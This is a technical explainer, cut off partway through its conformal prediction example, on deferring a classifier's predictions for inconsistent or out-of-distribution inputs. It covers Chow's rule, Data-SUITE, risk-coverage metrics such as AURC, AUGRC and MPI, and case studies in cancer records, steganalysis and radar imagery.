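# Deferring Predictions on Inconsistent Test Samples to Keep a Deployed Classifier Accurate

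## What it means to defer a prediction, and what makes a test sample inconsistent

In machine learning, deferral means withholding a model's answer on some inputs and passing those inputs to a person, another model or a further check. Engineers mostly use it with classifiers, which give each input one label from a fixed list, such as "will repay" or "will default" for a loan applicant. A classifier learns from a training set of past cases with known labels. It then labels every input it receives, including inputs that barely resemble the training cases. Deferral keeps people from acting on the labels most likely to be wrong.

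In *Data-SUITE*, Seedat, Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022) trained a classifier to predict death from prostate cancer on 20,000 patients from SEER, an American cancer registry programme, and ran it on 2,000 patients from CUTRACT, a British dataset. Each record gave the patient's age, PSA (the blood level of a protein that tends to rise with the disease), other illnesses, treatment, grade, stage and two scores for the look of the tumour tissue. Some British patients closely matched their nearest American counterparts. Others differed from their nearest counterparts in PSA, other illnesses, treatment and stage, but the classifier still labelled them.

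Simple checks would have missed these patients. Seedat and colleagues found no difference in PSA between the two countries' populations as a whole. American patients were aged 37 to 95 and had PSA values from 0 to 98, while British patients were aged 44 to 95 and had PSA values from 1 to 100. Nearly every British patient therefore falls within the American range on each feature taken separately, and the unfamiliar ones probably differ in how their values combine.

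### The basic terms

The British records here are a test set. The classifier did not learn from them, and they are labelled, so researchers can count its errors on them. Once the classifier is deployed on real cases, the true labels arrive late or never, so a decision to defer has to rest on the input and the classifier's output.

The system usually makes that decision by computing a flagging score for each input and comparing it with a threshold. It defers the inputs on the wrong side of the threshold (the flagged set), and the classifier answers the rest (the kept set). The wrong side can be above or below the threshold, because some scores rise with suspicion and others fall. If no person or other system takes over a flagged input, the system is abstaining rather than deferring, which is usually worse for the patient.

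Suppose a hospital runs 1,000 records through a classifier that labels 850 correctly. The hospital uses a flagging score to choose 200 records to send to a doctor, and these include 90 of the classifier's 150 errors. Coverage, the share of inputs that the classifier still answers, is 80%. Selective risk, the error rate on those inputs, is 60 out of 800, or 7.5%, compared with 15% on all 1,000 records.

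El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, wrote these quantities down for a pair (*f*, *g*), in which *f* is the classifier and *g* is a selection function. In the simplest version, *g*(*x*) equals 1 when the system keeps the input *x* and 0 when it does not. With E for the average over the population and ℓ for the loss (1 for a wrong label, 0 for a right one):

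coverage = E[*g*(*x*)]

selective risk = E[ℓ(*f*(*x*), *y*) · *g*(*x*)] / E[*g*(*x*)]

Neither number is enough on its own to judge a system. A system that rejects every input makes no errors, as El-Yaniv and Wiener remark, but it is useless. Selective risk also leaves out the doctor's mistakes on the 200 deferred records, which affect the hospital too.

### Three reasons a label may be wrong

A good flagging score picks out likely errors, and errors have several causes that leave different traces in the data.

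The first cause is that the input comes from a different distribution than the training data. Such a sample is called out-of-distribution (OOD), while a sample from the same distribution is called in-distribution (ID). *Cautious Deep Learning* (Hechtlinger, Póczos and Wasserman, 2019) fitted two standard classifiers to a small dataset of sepal and petal lengths from three species of iris. Given a flower from a fourth species, much larger than any in the dataset, either classifier would still assign it to one of the original three. In regions with few or no training flowers, the two classifiers gave very different labels, each with a probability near one.

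An inconsistent sample is harder to spot than one from a different population. It has feature values that are implausible given its other features and the training data, even if it comes from the same population as that data. Such samples can arise when the training set has few examples of some group or a skewed selection of them. Seedat and colleagues split a census table into training and test halves to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year. Their method ranked the test records by how well the training half supported them. The typical well-supported record was a younger, single, white man, and the typical poorly supported one was an older, married, black woman. Both halves came from the same table, so these women were not from a different population.

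Seedat and colleagues use "inconsistent" only for a record whose values fall outside the ranges estimated from the training data, and call a record "uncertain" when those ranges are wide. The profiles of the women and the unfamiliar British patients describe uncertain records. The classifier has little relevant training data for either group.

Test samples can also become inconsistent through drift, a change in the data over time. In Australian electricity records, Seedat and colleagues trained on data from 1996 to early 1997 and tested on the period up to 1998. The records that their method rated least trustworthy came mostly from the later months, when New South Wales had higher prices, lower demand and larger transfers of power to or from Victoria. Some drift, however, does not show in the features. Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, gives the example of a cough,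 which is usually minor but pointed to a possible coronavirus infection during the pandemic. The recorded symptoms are the same but the likely diagnosis has changed, so this drift cannot be detected from the features alone.

The third cause is ambiguity. Two men can have the same age, PSA, stage, tumour scores and treatment, yet one dies and the other survives, and neither record is unusual. Valdenegro-Toro calls this data uncertainty and contrasts it with model uncertainty, which shrinks as the training set grows. More training data can improve predictions for a subgroup with few records, but more records with the same columns will not separate these two men. An ambiguous case needs information that the table lacks, such as a scan, so deferring it to a doctor who sees only the same eight columns would probably gain little.

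The line between inconsistent and OOD samples is partly a matter of convention. A strict reader could call every British patient OOD, because a British dataset is not drawn from an American registry. Seedat and colleagues use a narrower test, counting a record as OOD only if it falls outside the support of the training distribution, meaning that distribution could not produce it. They ran four OOD and outlier detectors on their three datasets, and the records these flagged overlapped by only 1% to 18% with those their own method flagged. They concluded that their records were unlikely to be OOD, but detectors often miss OOD samples that lie close to the training data, which weakens this inference. Valdenegro-Toro would also define OOD differently. If a training set of cats and dogs lacks certain breeds, he describes a hole in the data and counts the missing breeds as OOD. Under any of these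 definitions, the low overlap means that a team installing a standard OOD detector should not assume it will find the records that a feature-by-feature check finds.

### Why one flag misses the other errors

The most common flagging score is the classifier's confidence, the probability it gives to its top label. In a neural network, this is the maximum softmax probability (MSP). Softmax is the last step, which turns the network's outputs into positive numbers that sum to one. MSP is a natural way to find ambiguous inputs, because when two labels fit equally well, the probability is split between them, which lowers the maximum.

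It can fail badly on unfamiliar inputs, and Hechtlinger and colleagues explain why with Bayes' rule:

p(*y* | *x*) = p(*x* | *y*) · p(*y*) / p(*x*)

The left side is the probability of label *y* given the features *x*, which is what most classifiers estimate. The right side contains p(*x* | *y*), which measures how typical the features are of that label, and p(*x*), which measures how common they are overall. Suppose there are three equally common species, and a strange flower has a density of 10⁻⁹ under the first and 10⁻¹² under each of the others. In practice, none of the three produces such flowers. But dividing by p(*x*) rescales the three numbers to sum to one, so the first species gets a probability of about 99.8%, and the result no longer shows that p(*x*) was tiny.

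A score for how typical the features are has the opposite weakness. It will not flag the two men with identical records, because nothing about their features is unusual. The method of Seedat and colleagues learns from the features without using the labels, so it cannot detect that two labels are equally likely.

Hechtlinger and colleagues' classifier returns a set of labels, which is empty when the input resembles no class and holds several labels when the input fits several. They also point out that methods that keep every label whose p(*y* | *x*) exceeds a threshold are most likely to return an empty set when all the labels tie, which is when the set should contain all of them. An empty set from such a method therefore does not necessarily mean that the input is unlike the training data.

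Flagging samples by uncertainty produces some errors even when the inconsistent samples are easy to distinguish. Valdenegro-Toro trained a network on images of handwritten digits, showed it images of clothing, and used the spread of the predicted probabilities as the flagging score. A randomly chosen clothing image scored as more uncertain than a randomly chosen digit about 97% of the time. But some clothing images received very low uncertainty and some malformed digits received high uncertainty, so a single threshold would keep some of the clothing and flag some legitimate digits.

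### From the reject option to checking the data

Deferral has long been studied under the name "reject option". *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) distinguishes two versions of the problem. The cost-based version assigns penalties to errors and rejections and minimises the expected total. In the bounded version, the user sets the highest selective risk they will tolerate, and the goal is to maximise coverage within that limit.

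The cost-based version goes back to C. K. Chow, whom *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* credits with proposing it in 1970; he had written on rejection as early as 1957. Rabanser (2025), in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, sets out the simplest form. A correct label costs nothing, a wrong label costs 1, and a rejection costs a fixed amount *c*. If the top label has probability *p*, answering has an expected cost of 1 − *p* and rejecting costs *c*. Rejecting is therefore cheaper whenever

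*p* < 1 − *c*

Chow's rule defers a case when the classifier's top probability is below 1 − *c*, where *c* is the cost of a review divided by the cost of a wrong label. If a doctor's review costs a fifth as much as a wrong label, *c* is 0.2 and the system should defer every case whose top probability is below 0.8. With two labels, the top probability is never below 0.5, so the rule never defers if a review costs more than half as much as a wrong label.

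Chow's rule needs the true probabilities, but a real classifier has only estimates. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that the rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections when these estimates are inaccurate, and proposed a separate threshold for each class as a remedy. The rule also needs a numerical penalty for rejecting a sample, and in many applications nobody can choose a sensible value. Geifman and El-Yaniv give the example of setting the penalty for disengaging a car's autopilot.

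El-Yaniv and Wiener studied how low the error can go for a given coverage, in an idealised setting where some rule in the learner's family of candidates labels every input correctly. There, a learner can guarantee zero errors on the inputs it keeps by answering only where all the candidates that fit the training data agree. For a finite family, the share of inputs it must reject shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the number of training examples. For infinite families, including linear classifiers, they showed that an unfavourable distribution can force the learner to reject everything. Real data are noisy, so the guarantee does not carry over directly. The result is still useful because it shows that thresholding confidence is not the best way to select inputs in this setting, whereas they observed that most existing reject mechanisms relied on ambiguity or low confidence.

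Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, applied the risk-coverage view to deep networks. They left the trained network unchanged, used a confidence score such as MSP, and chose the threshold on labelled images not used in training. On ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes, they counted an error when the true label was not among the network's five best guesses. They could guarantee an error of 2% with 99.9% probability while the network answered almost 60% of the test images. But the guarantee depends on future images coming from the same distribution as those used to set the threshold, and a move from American to British patients breaks that assumption. Rabanser notes that confidence estimates can become unreliable under such shifts, so that the system either rejects too many inputs or answers ones it should have deferred.

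Data-SUITE (Seedat et al., 2022) instead predicts a plausible range for each feature of a record and checks the actual values against those ranges, without consulting the classifier. A team can therefore use the same flags with any classifier trained on that data, and can inspect a new dataset before training one. But a record may be odd in a column the classifier barely uses, in which case deferring it wastes a doctor's time. The classifier may also be unreliable on a record that looks ordinary. How closely the flags match the classifier's actual errors has to be tested, and can differ from one dataset to the next.

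Someone building a deferral system first chooses a flagging score, which determines what kinds of error the system can find. They then measure the gain on labelled test data at several levels of coverage, because a lower error rate means little without knowing how many cases the system deferred. They can set the threshold using a penalty for deferral, a ceiling on selective risk, or the number of cases reviewers can handle. The deferred cases have to go to someone with enough time, and preferably enough extra information, to do better than the classifier.

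## How deferral changes accuracy, and how to measure the gain

Deferral withholds some of the classifier's labels without changing any of them. Accuracy on the kept set therefore rises only if the withheld labels were less accurate than the kept ones, and a short calculation gives the size of the rise.

Let *A* be the classifier's accuracy on all inputs, *K* its accuracy on the kept set, *F* its accuracy on the flagged set, and *q* the share of inputs that the system flags. Overall accuracy is a weighted average:

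*A* = (1 − *q*) · *K* + *q* · *F*

Subtracting both sides from *K* gives

*K* − *A* = *q* · (*K* − *F*)

The gain in accuracy is the flagged share times the difference in accuracy between kept and flagged inputs. The hospital sends 200 of its 1,000 records to a doctor. Its classifier is right on 92.5% of the kept records and 55% of the flagged ones, so the gain is 0.2 × 37.5 = 7.5 points, from 85% on all records to 92.5% on the kept ones.

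This is arithmetic, so it holds for any classifier, flagging score and test set. If the flags are unrelated to the errors, *K* and *F* are equal on average, so the average gain is zero however many inputs the system defers. If the flagged inputs are easier than the rest, deferral lowers accuracy.

The gain also depends on how many inconsistent inputs arrive. Suppose a classifier labels 90% of consistent records and 60% of inconsistent ones correctly, and the flagging score flags 80% of the inconsistent records and 10% of the consistent ones. When 40% of incoming records are inconsistent, deferral raises accuracy from 78% to 86.1%. When only 5% are, it raises accuracy from 88.5% to 89.7%, and about 70% of the records sent to the reviewer are consistent ones flagged by mistake. Results from a test set with many inconsistent records will therefore overstate the gain for a hospital that sees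 few of them.

### A worked case: hidden messages in images

Steganography hides a message inside an ordinary file, and steganalysis tries to detect it. *Detection of Classifier Inconsistencies in Image Steganalysis* (Lerch-Hostalot and Megías, 2019) checks one classifier against another. The main classifier labels an image as clean or as carrying a message. The second learns from the same images with another random message hidden in each, so it separates images with one message from images with two.

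At test time the system hides a random message in a copy of the test image. If the main classifier labelled the original clean, the second classifier should find one message in the copy, and if the main classifier found a message, the second should find two. In addition, the second classifier should never find two messages in the original, and the main one should never label the copy clean. The system flags any image that breaks one of these rules. (The "inconsistency" in the paper's title is this disagreement between classifiers, which is a different thing from implausible feature values.)

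The first test used 1,000 images from the same database as the training images, half of them with hidden messages. The main classifier made 244 errors. The check flagged 482 images, and the classifier had mislabelled 81 of the remaining 518, so the error rate fell from 24.4% on all images to 15.6% on those kept. Keeping 518 images at random would have left about 126 errors. The other 163 errors were among the flagged images, so the classifier was right on 66.2% of those images. The identity gives the same gain, 0.482 × (84.4 − 66.2) = 8.8 points.

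Someone still has to label the 482 flagged images. If that reviewer is right on a share *r* of them, the accuracy of the whole system is (1 − *q*) · *K* + *q* · *r*, and its change from the classifier working alone is

*q* · (*r* − *F*)

The system improves only if the reviewer is right on more than 66.2% of the flagged images, whatever the accuracy on the kept set. A reviewer who tossed a coin would lower the system's accuracy from 75.6% to 67.8%, even though accuracy on the kept set would still rise by 8.8 points. A reviewer who is right 90% of the time would raise it to 87.1%, and a perfect one to 91.9%, because the reviewer never sees the 81 errors in the kept set. A team has to measure *r* on flagged images, because a reviewer who does well on typical images may do much worse on the hard ones.

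The same check raised the error rate when Lerch-Hostalot and Megías took the test images from a second database. It flagged 873 of 1,000 images, and the error rate was 70.9% on the 127 it kept, compared with 45.3% on all 1,000. The main classifier had labelled 939 of the images as carrying a message, when only 500 did. The check misses an error when both classifiers go wrong in matching ways, and 89 of the 90 errors in the kept set were clean images labelled as carrying a message. A rerun with 10,000 test images also raised the error rate, from 43.3% to 64.3%, so chance in a small sample does not explain the result.

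The number of flags was more informative than the individual flags. Lerch-Hostalot and Megías argue that a classifier guesses on images it cannot handle and gets about half of them right, so in a balanced test set the flagged share should be about twice the error rate. Here the flagged share was 87.3%, which implies an error rate of 43.7%, close to the true 45.3%. A team that watched the count would have known to stop using the classifier on these images instead of trusting the unflagged labels, which were less accurate than the flagged ones.

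### Outliers that the classifier labels correctly

A flag based on distance from the training data can fail in a milder way, by deferring inputs that the classifier handles well. Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues reported a clear case with radar images in *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (November 2025). They trained 50 copies of a network to recognise ten kinds of target in simulated images with heavy random noise added, and studied four of the copies closely. They scored each image by its distance, in the network's last hidden layer, from its nearest neighbour in a reference set of noisy simulated images. They set the threshold to flag about 1% of such noisy images.

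They then removed the noise. The four networks labelled between 91% and 99% of the clean simulated images correctly, but the score flagged between 48% and 92% of those images as outliers. For network A, it flagged two-thirds of the images, and accuracy was 98.9% on the kept images and 98.2% on the flagged ones. Deferral would have raised accuracy by half a percentage point and required a review of 891 images. For network B, accuracy was higher on the flagged images (91.7%) than on the kept ones (83.2%). Deferral would have lowered accuracy by 7.8 percentage points, though the exact figure is uncertain because only 107 images were kept.

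On real radar images, the networks did make more errors on the flagged images. Network A was right on 76.3% of the unflagged images and 52.2% of the flagged ones, and the other three networks were also less accurate on flagged images, by 10 to 16 points. Rainey and colleagues still conclude that OOD detection cannot replace a measure of model performance. In their figures, the score flagged a larger share of the clean simulated images than of the real ones, although the simulated images were the easiest to classify. If a stream held both sets in equal numbers, network A would be right on 83.6% of the kept images and 83.8% of the flagged ones, so deferring the flagged images would not improve accuracy. A team therefore has to estimate *K* − *F* on the mixture of inputs it expects to receive.

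### Comparing two scores on ten inputs

Most flagging scores have an adjustable threshold, so the set of predictions kept under each score depends on where the threshold is set. A fair comparison of scores has to hold some quantity fixed or average over thresholds, and this choice can change which score comes out ahead. In an invented example, a classifier labels ten inputs and gets three wrong. Score X and score Y each rank the inputs from most to least trusted, and the system defers the least trusted first.

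| Rank | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score X | wrong | right | right | right | right | right | right | right | wrong | wrong |
| Score Y | right | right | right | right | wrong | wrong | right | wrong | right | right |

The next table compares them with a random order, averaged over many draws, and with a perfect one that puts all three errors last.

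| Measure | Score X | Score Y | Random | Perfect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kept accuracy with three flags | 85.7% | 71.4% | 70% | 100% |
| Risk at 80% coverage | 12.5% | 37.5% | 30% | 12.5% |
| Risk at 40% coverage | 25% | 0% | 30% | 0% |
| Coverage at a risk of at most 15% | 80% | 40% | none | 80% |
| Coverage at a risk of at most 5% | none | 40% | none | 70% |
| AURC (lower is better) | 0.324 | 0.183 | 0.300 | 0.065 |
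| AUGRC (lower is better) | 0.130 | 0.140 | 0.165 | 0.060 |
| Mean Performance Improvement (higher is better) | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0 | 0.56 |

Kept accuracy at the same number of flags is the simplest of these measures, and risk at a fixed coverage is the same comparison stated as an error rate. Both suit a team whose reviewers can take a fixed number of cases. *ShiftGuard* (2026), a study of image classifiers, reports risk at coverages of 50%, 70%, 80% and 90%, which shows whether one score is better at all of these coverages or only at some. Here score X is better if reviewers can take two or three cases in ten, and score Y is better if they can take six.

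Coverage at a fixed risk suits a team that has an error limit and wants to automate as much as the limit allows. It is sensitive to errors near the top of the ranking. Score X has a single confident mistake, and with only ten inputs this rules out every coverage at a 5% limit. *SIEVES* (Rodriguez and Rohrbach, 2026) gives a realistic case, in which OpenAI's o3 model correctly answered 85.9% of questions about high-resolution images. The AURCs were close, at 9.1% for an untrained confidence score and 8.4% for the score trained in the paper. At a 5% risk limit, however, the untrained score allowed the system to answer 0% of the questions and the trained one 23.1%.

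A team that uses the test labels to pick the threshold will overstate its coverage. It should choose the threshold on a calibration set and then check the risk on the test set. A guarantee about future data also requires a statistical bound on the error rate.

### AURC and AUGRC

AURC averages selective risk over every possible coverage. For *N* test inputs, let *R*ₖ be the error rate among the *k* most trusted inputs. Then

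AURC = (1/*N*) · (*R*₁ + *R*₂ + … + *R*_N)

AURC figures are comparable only when the same code computed them in the same way, because studies differ in the details of the calculation. If tied scores are not handled explicitly, the result depends on the order of the tied inputs in the file. *ShiftGuard* uses the expected risk under a random order within each tied group. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) integrates the curve from a coverage of 1/*n* rather than from zero, and divides by the width of that range. It also trained and tested on five splits of the data, rescaling the confidences separately in each, and notes that the AURC of the pooled predictions can differ appreciably from the mean of the five separate values.

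The larger difficulty is how much each error counts. An error at rank *t* raises the risk at rank *t* and at every later rank, so it adds

(1/*N*) · (1/*t* + 1/(*t*+1) + … + 1/*N*)

to the total. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) writes these weights out for the general case. With ten inputs, an error at the top of the ranking adds 0.293 and an error at the bottom adds 0.010. With 10,000 inputs, an error at the very top counts about 14 times as much as one in the middle. Because of its one confident mistake, score X has an AURC worse than random deferral, even though deferring its two least trusted inputs would cut the error rate from 30% to 12.5%.

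Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, proposed a replacement. They divide the number of errors in the kept set by the number of all inputs instead of the number kept, and call the result generalised risk. In the steganalysis test the selective risk is 81/518, or 15.6%, and the generalised risk is 81/1,000, or 8.1%. The first is the chance that a label is wrong given that the system kept it. The second is the chance that an incoming image ends up with a wrong label that nobody reviews. AUGRC, the area under the generalised risk-coverage curve, is the average of generalised risk over all coverages:

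AUGRC = (1/*N*) · (*G*₁ + *G*₂ + … + *G*_N), where *G*ₖ = (errors among the *k* most trusted) / *N*

An error at rank *t* now adds (*N* − *t* + 1)/*N*², so its weight falls in a straight line from the top of the ranking to the bottom. With 10,000 inputs, an error at the top counts twice as much as one in the middle. Traub and colleagues also derive a formula that links AUGRC to two familiar quantities:

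AUGRC = (1 − AUROC_f) · acc · (1 − acc) + ½ · (1 − acc)²

Here acc is the classifier's accuracy and AUROC_f, the failure AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen correct label gets a higher confidence than a randomly chosen error. It is 14/21 for score X and 13/21 for score Y. For ten inputs the formula gives 0.115 and 0.125, each 0.015 below the value in the table, because the sum over ten steps is larger than the smooth area. The difference disappears as *N* grows. Random scores have a failure AUROC of one half, which gives an AUGRC of half the error rate. AUGRC always improves when accuracy or the ranking improves and the other stays fixed, but AURC sometimes does not.

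Traub and colleagues found this problem on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs in ten classes. They compared two systems, and AURC favoured the one with the less accurate classifier and the worse ranking of errors. Four confident errors, out of 446 in total, produced the peaks in the better system's risk curve up to a coverage of about 27%. Many of the images behind such errors were ambiguous or mislabelled, so a few labelling mistakes can decide an AURC comparison. In a test of 13 confidence scores on six datasets, switching from AURC to AUGRC changed the top three on five of the datasets.

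AUGRC is the better default for comparing methods, but a confident error can matter a great deal in a particular application. Suppose a team plans to answer only the 40% of cases it trusts most. Score Y makes no errors on those cases and score X gets one in four wrong, yet AUGRC ranks score X higher because X does better at coverages the team will never use. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) reports a similar conflict in an experiment, where one policy led at coverages of 50% to 70% and had the better area but was worse at 80%. When a team knows which range of coverages it will use, Traub and colleagues suggest computing the area over only that range.

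Generalised risk also falls whenever the system defers more, even at random, because the number of errors in the kept set can only shrink. It is therefore meaningful at a single threshold only alongside the coverage. *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification* (2026) reports both areas and does not count images deferred to radiologists as correctly classified. Counting them as correct would assume that the reviewer is perfect.

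### Mean Performance Improvement

Seedat and colleagues used a different summary for Data-SUITE. They sorted the test records by how wide the estimated feature ranges were and compared the two ends of the list:

MPI = average over *p* of [accuracy on the *p* most certain records − accuracy on the *p* most uncertain records]

The share *p* runs from 5% to 100% in steps of 5%, except in the ten-input example, which uses steps of 10%. A random order gives an MPI of about zero, and a negative MPI means the classifier did better on the records rated uncertain.

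MPI and the gain from deferral are different quantities that are easy to confuse. The two groups divide the test set between them only at *p* = 50%, where, by the identity, the gain is half the difference in accuracy. For smaller values of *p*, the records in the middle belong to neither group. For larger values, the groups overlap. At 80% they share three-quarters of their records, and at 100% they are identical, so the last term of MPI is always zero. When both are computed over the same values of *p*, MPI equals the AURC of the reversed ranking minus the AURC of the ranking itself, so it also gives extra weight to errors at the two ends of the ranking.

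Its highest possible value depends on the classifier's error rate *e*. For a perfect ranking and small steps, the MPI is

−*e* · ln *e* − (1 − *e*) · ln(1 − *e*)

which is 0.20 when the classifier is wrong on 5% of the records, 0.42 at 15% and 0.69 at 50%. Seedat and colleagues report an MPI of 0.11 on the British cancer patients and 0.64 on the census records. These figures do not mean that the method worked six times better on the census data. By the formula, an MPI of 0.64 is possible only if the classifier mislabelled about a third of the census records or more, so the high value partly reflects how much there was to improve. Comparisons between methods on the same dataset and with the same classifier avoid this problem.

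### The gap to a perfect ranking

It helps to know how much room a better score would have. A perfect ranking puts every correct label ahead of every error. If the classifier's overall accuracy is *a*, the kept accuracy at coverage *c* is then

1 when *c* ≤ *a*, and *a*/*c* when *c* > *a*

In *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (October 2025), Rabanser and Papernot analysed the shortfall from this curve, which they call the selective classification gap. The steganalysis check kept 51.8% of the images. The classifier had labelled 75.6% correctly, so a perfect ranking would have kept no errors, and the gap at that coverage is 15.6 points. Averaged over all coverages, the gap equals the excess AURC (E-AURC), which is the AURC minus the AURC of a perfect ranking. The E-AURC is 0.259 for score X and 0.118 for score Y.

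Rabanser and Papernot show that the gap is at most the sum of five terms. The first comes from noise in the labels, as with the two men whose records are identical but whose outcomes differ. The second comes from a classifier too simple for the task. The third, ranking error, comes from the flagging score. It is the average chance of a correct label in the best possible kept set of a given size, minus the average chance in the set that the score keeps. The fourth is sampling error, which shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of test inputs. The fifth covers imperfect training and changes in the data after training.

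Their experiments varied these causes one at a time. On image benchmarks, more capable networks came closer to the perfect curve, and accuracy at a given coverage was lower on images whose human labellers disagreed more. The gap from the perfect curve also widened as the researchers corrupted the test images more heavily. It also appeared in a cancer-detection dataset whose test images came from a different hospital system, similar to the case of the American classifier and the British patients.

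Calibration, a popular remedy, does little to close the gap. It adjusts a classifier's probabilities so that, for example, labels with a stated confidence of 80% are right 80% of the time. Any adjustment that preserves the order of the scores also preserves the kept set at each coverage, so the gap does not change. Temperature scaling, the most common method, divides the network's raw outputs by a constant before the softmax step. This can slightly change how inputs are ordered by MSP score, but only when there are more than two classes.

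On CIFAR-100, Rabanser and Papernot found that temperature scaling made the probabilities more accurate but left the gap almost unchanged. Averaging the outputs of five separately trained networks reduced the gap most, because averaging can change how inputs are ranked. They advise against histogram binning because it gives all the scores in an interval the same value, which erases their order. Calibration is still worth doing for Chow's rule, which compares the probability itself with a cost.

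The five terms help diagnose the gap, but they are not exact shares of it. Their sum is an upper limit on the gap, and Rabanser and Papernot point out that the terms interact. For instance, a larger network often improves both the labels and the ranking. Label noise alone can make the perfect curve unreachable, so a remaining gap does not prove that the flagging score is poor.

### Why success at detecting OOD inputs does not measure the gain

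Many papers on flagging report only an AUROC for separating OOD from ID inputs, which is the chance that a randomly chosen OOD input gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen ID input. Valdenegro-Toro's figure of about 97% for clothing and digits is one example. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) points out that this AUROC has the same formula as failure AUROC, but its labels mark outliers instead of errors. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016) had already treated detecting outliers and detecting errors as separate problems.

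The outlier version leaves out the OOD share and the classifier's accuracy on each group, which determine the gain from deferral. If a detector separates ID from OOD inputs perfectly, its AUROC is 1 whatever these values are. The accuracy gained by deferring every OOD input is the OOD share times the difference between ID accuracy and OOD accuracy, which is zero if the classifier is equally accurate on both groups.

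Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, measured how many of a network's errors a perfect OOD detector would miss. They ran 54 tests, combining three image datasets, nine kinds of OOD data for each, and two network designs. They knew which images were OOD, so they could simulate the perfect detector. The most favourable tests for it were those where the OOD images belonged to classes unknown to the network, because every label on those images was wrong. In most of these tests it still missed more than 7% of the network's errors, which were on ID images. When the OOD images were blurred, brightened, pixelated or altered by an attacker, it missed a larger share and also rejected many correct labels. One network's accuracy was 93.7% on the original photographs and 80.4% after a moderate increase in brightness, so a detector that rejects all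 the brightened images discards about four correct labels for every wrong one.

Guérin and colleagues then compared six real detectors and found that the ranking by OOD detection differed from the ranking by errors caught. *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection* (2023) makes the same point with a constructed example, in which the best possible OOD detector has the highest AUROC but does not make a good selective classifier. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) discusses evidence that detectors often flag mislabelled ID inputs as OOD. An OOD benchmark counts these flags as mistakes, although deferring those inputs is the right decision.

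How easily a data shift can be detected also does not show how much harm it does. *CURE-OOD* (2026) studied models that predict patients' survival and compared their loss of predictive quality with the success of OOD detection over 16 combinations of task and data shift. For one of its three detectors, the correlation was 0.26 and the rank correlation was 0.05. Sixteen points are too few for a precise estimate, but they do not support the idea that harmful shifts are easier to detect. In *Understanding and Mitigating Representation Drift of Code Models under Software Distribution Shifts* (2026), models that classify program code lost much of their performance under one kind of shift, while every detector had an AUROC below 59%, not far above the 50% of random guessing.

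*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) argues that scores based on a classifier's uncertainty are a poor way to detect inputs from another distribution. This matters less for deferral, because uncertainty about the label often predicts an error. A benchmark on brain recordings found one such score that was weak at detecting out-of-distribution inputs but informative about errors on in-distribution inputs.

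OOD AUROC is a reasonable guide when nearly all the classifier's errors are on OOD inputs and nearly all its labels for those inputs are wrong. Otherwise, failure AUROC is a better guide, though it doesn't measure the classifier's accuracy. Some flagging methods change how the network is trained, so they can raise failure AUROC while making the classifier less accurate.

### A checklist for evaluation

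- State the accuracy without deferral, the number of flags, and the accuracy on both the kept and the flagged sets. Readers can then check the identity, and they know what accuracy a reviewer has to beat.

- Compare with random deferral of the same number of inputs. As *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026) notes, its expected risk equals the overall error rate at every coverage. Individual random draws vary, so repeat them. In the first steganalysis test, the error rate on 518 randomly kept images would usually fall between about 22% and 27%, which makes the observed 15.6% hard to put down to chance.

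- Match the number of flags when comparing scores. A check without an adjustable threshold fixes the number, and the rival score should then defer the same number of inputs. Lerch-Hostalot and Megías compared their check with no deferral. To learn whether it beats plain confidence, a team would also have to defer the 482 images on which the main classifier was least confident.

- Give intervals over training seeds and over test samples. The 50 radar networks differed only in their random starting weights, yet their accuracy on one set of real images ranged from 70% to 87%. Traub and colleagues drew 500 resamples of each test set to check that their rankings were stable. Small kept sets need the most caution. On a third image database, the steganalysis check kept 50 of 1,000 images with 13 errors, an error rate of 26% with a 95% interval from about 16% to 40%. In the larger rerun, which also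 used fewer training images, the rate was 43.9%.

- Count OOD inputs in the kept set as errors when they belong to none of the classifier's classes. Suppose a system keeps 800 ID inputs with 40 errors, along with 50 inputs from unknown classes. Its risk is 5% if the evaluation ignores those 50 and 10.6% if it counts them. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026) computes AURC on such mixed test sets, and adds versions with two thresholds, DS-F1 and DS-AURC. OOD inputs that do have a valid label, such as brightened photographs, count as right or wrong in the usual way.

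## Checking each feature of a record against the training data

Many adults weigh 45 kg and many are 190 cm tall, but very few adults have both measurements. A range check on each column would accept such a record. A system can catch it by predicting each value from the rest of the record and measuring how far the recorded value is from the prediction.

Two methods check each feature of a record in a table against the training data, without using the classifier or its labels. They are Data-SUITE, from Seedat and colleagues, and DAGnosis, from Huynh, Berrevoets and colleagues (2024), which aims to fix two weaknesses of Data-SUITE. All three Data-SUITE authors also worked on DAGnosis. Both methods compute a plausible range for every feature. They set the width of that range by conformal prediction, which turns any predictor's guesses into intervals with a chosen error rate.

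### Conformal prediction

Suppose a hospital wants to check the weights in its records. It trains a predictor to guess weight from height, and keeps nine patients out of the training as a calibration set. It then runs the predictor on these nine patients and sorts the errors, in kilograms:

1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 9, 12

A new patient is 180 cm tall, and the predictor estimates a weight of 78 kg. If the hospital accepts an interval that misses the true weight 20% of the time, it takes the eighth smallest error, 9 kg, and uses the interval from 69 to 87 kg.

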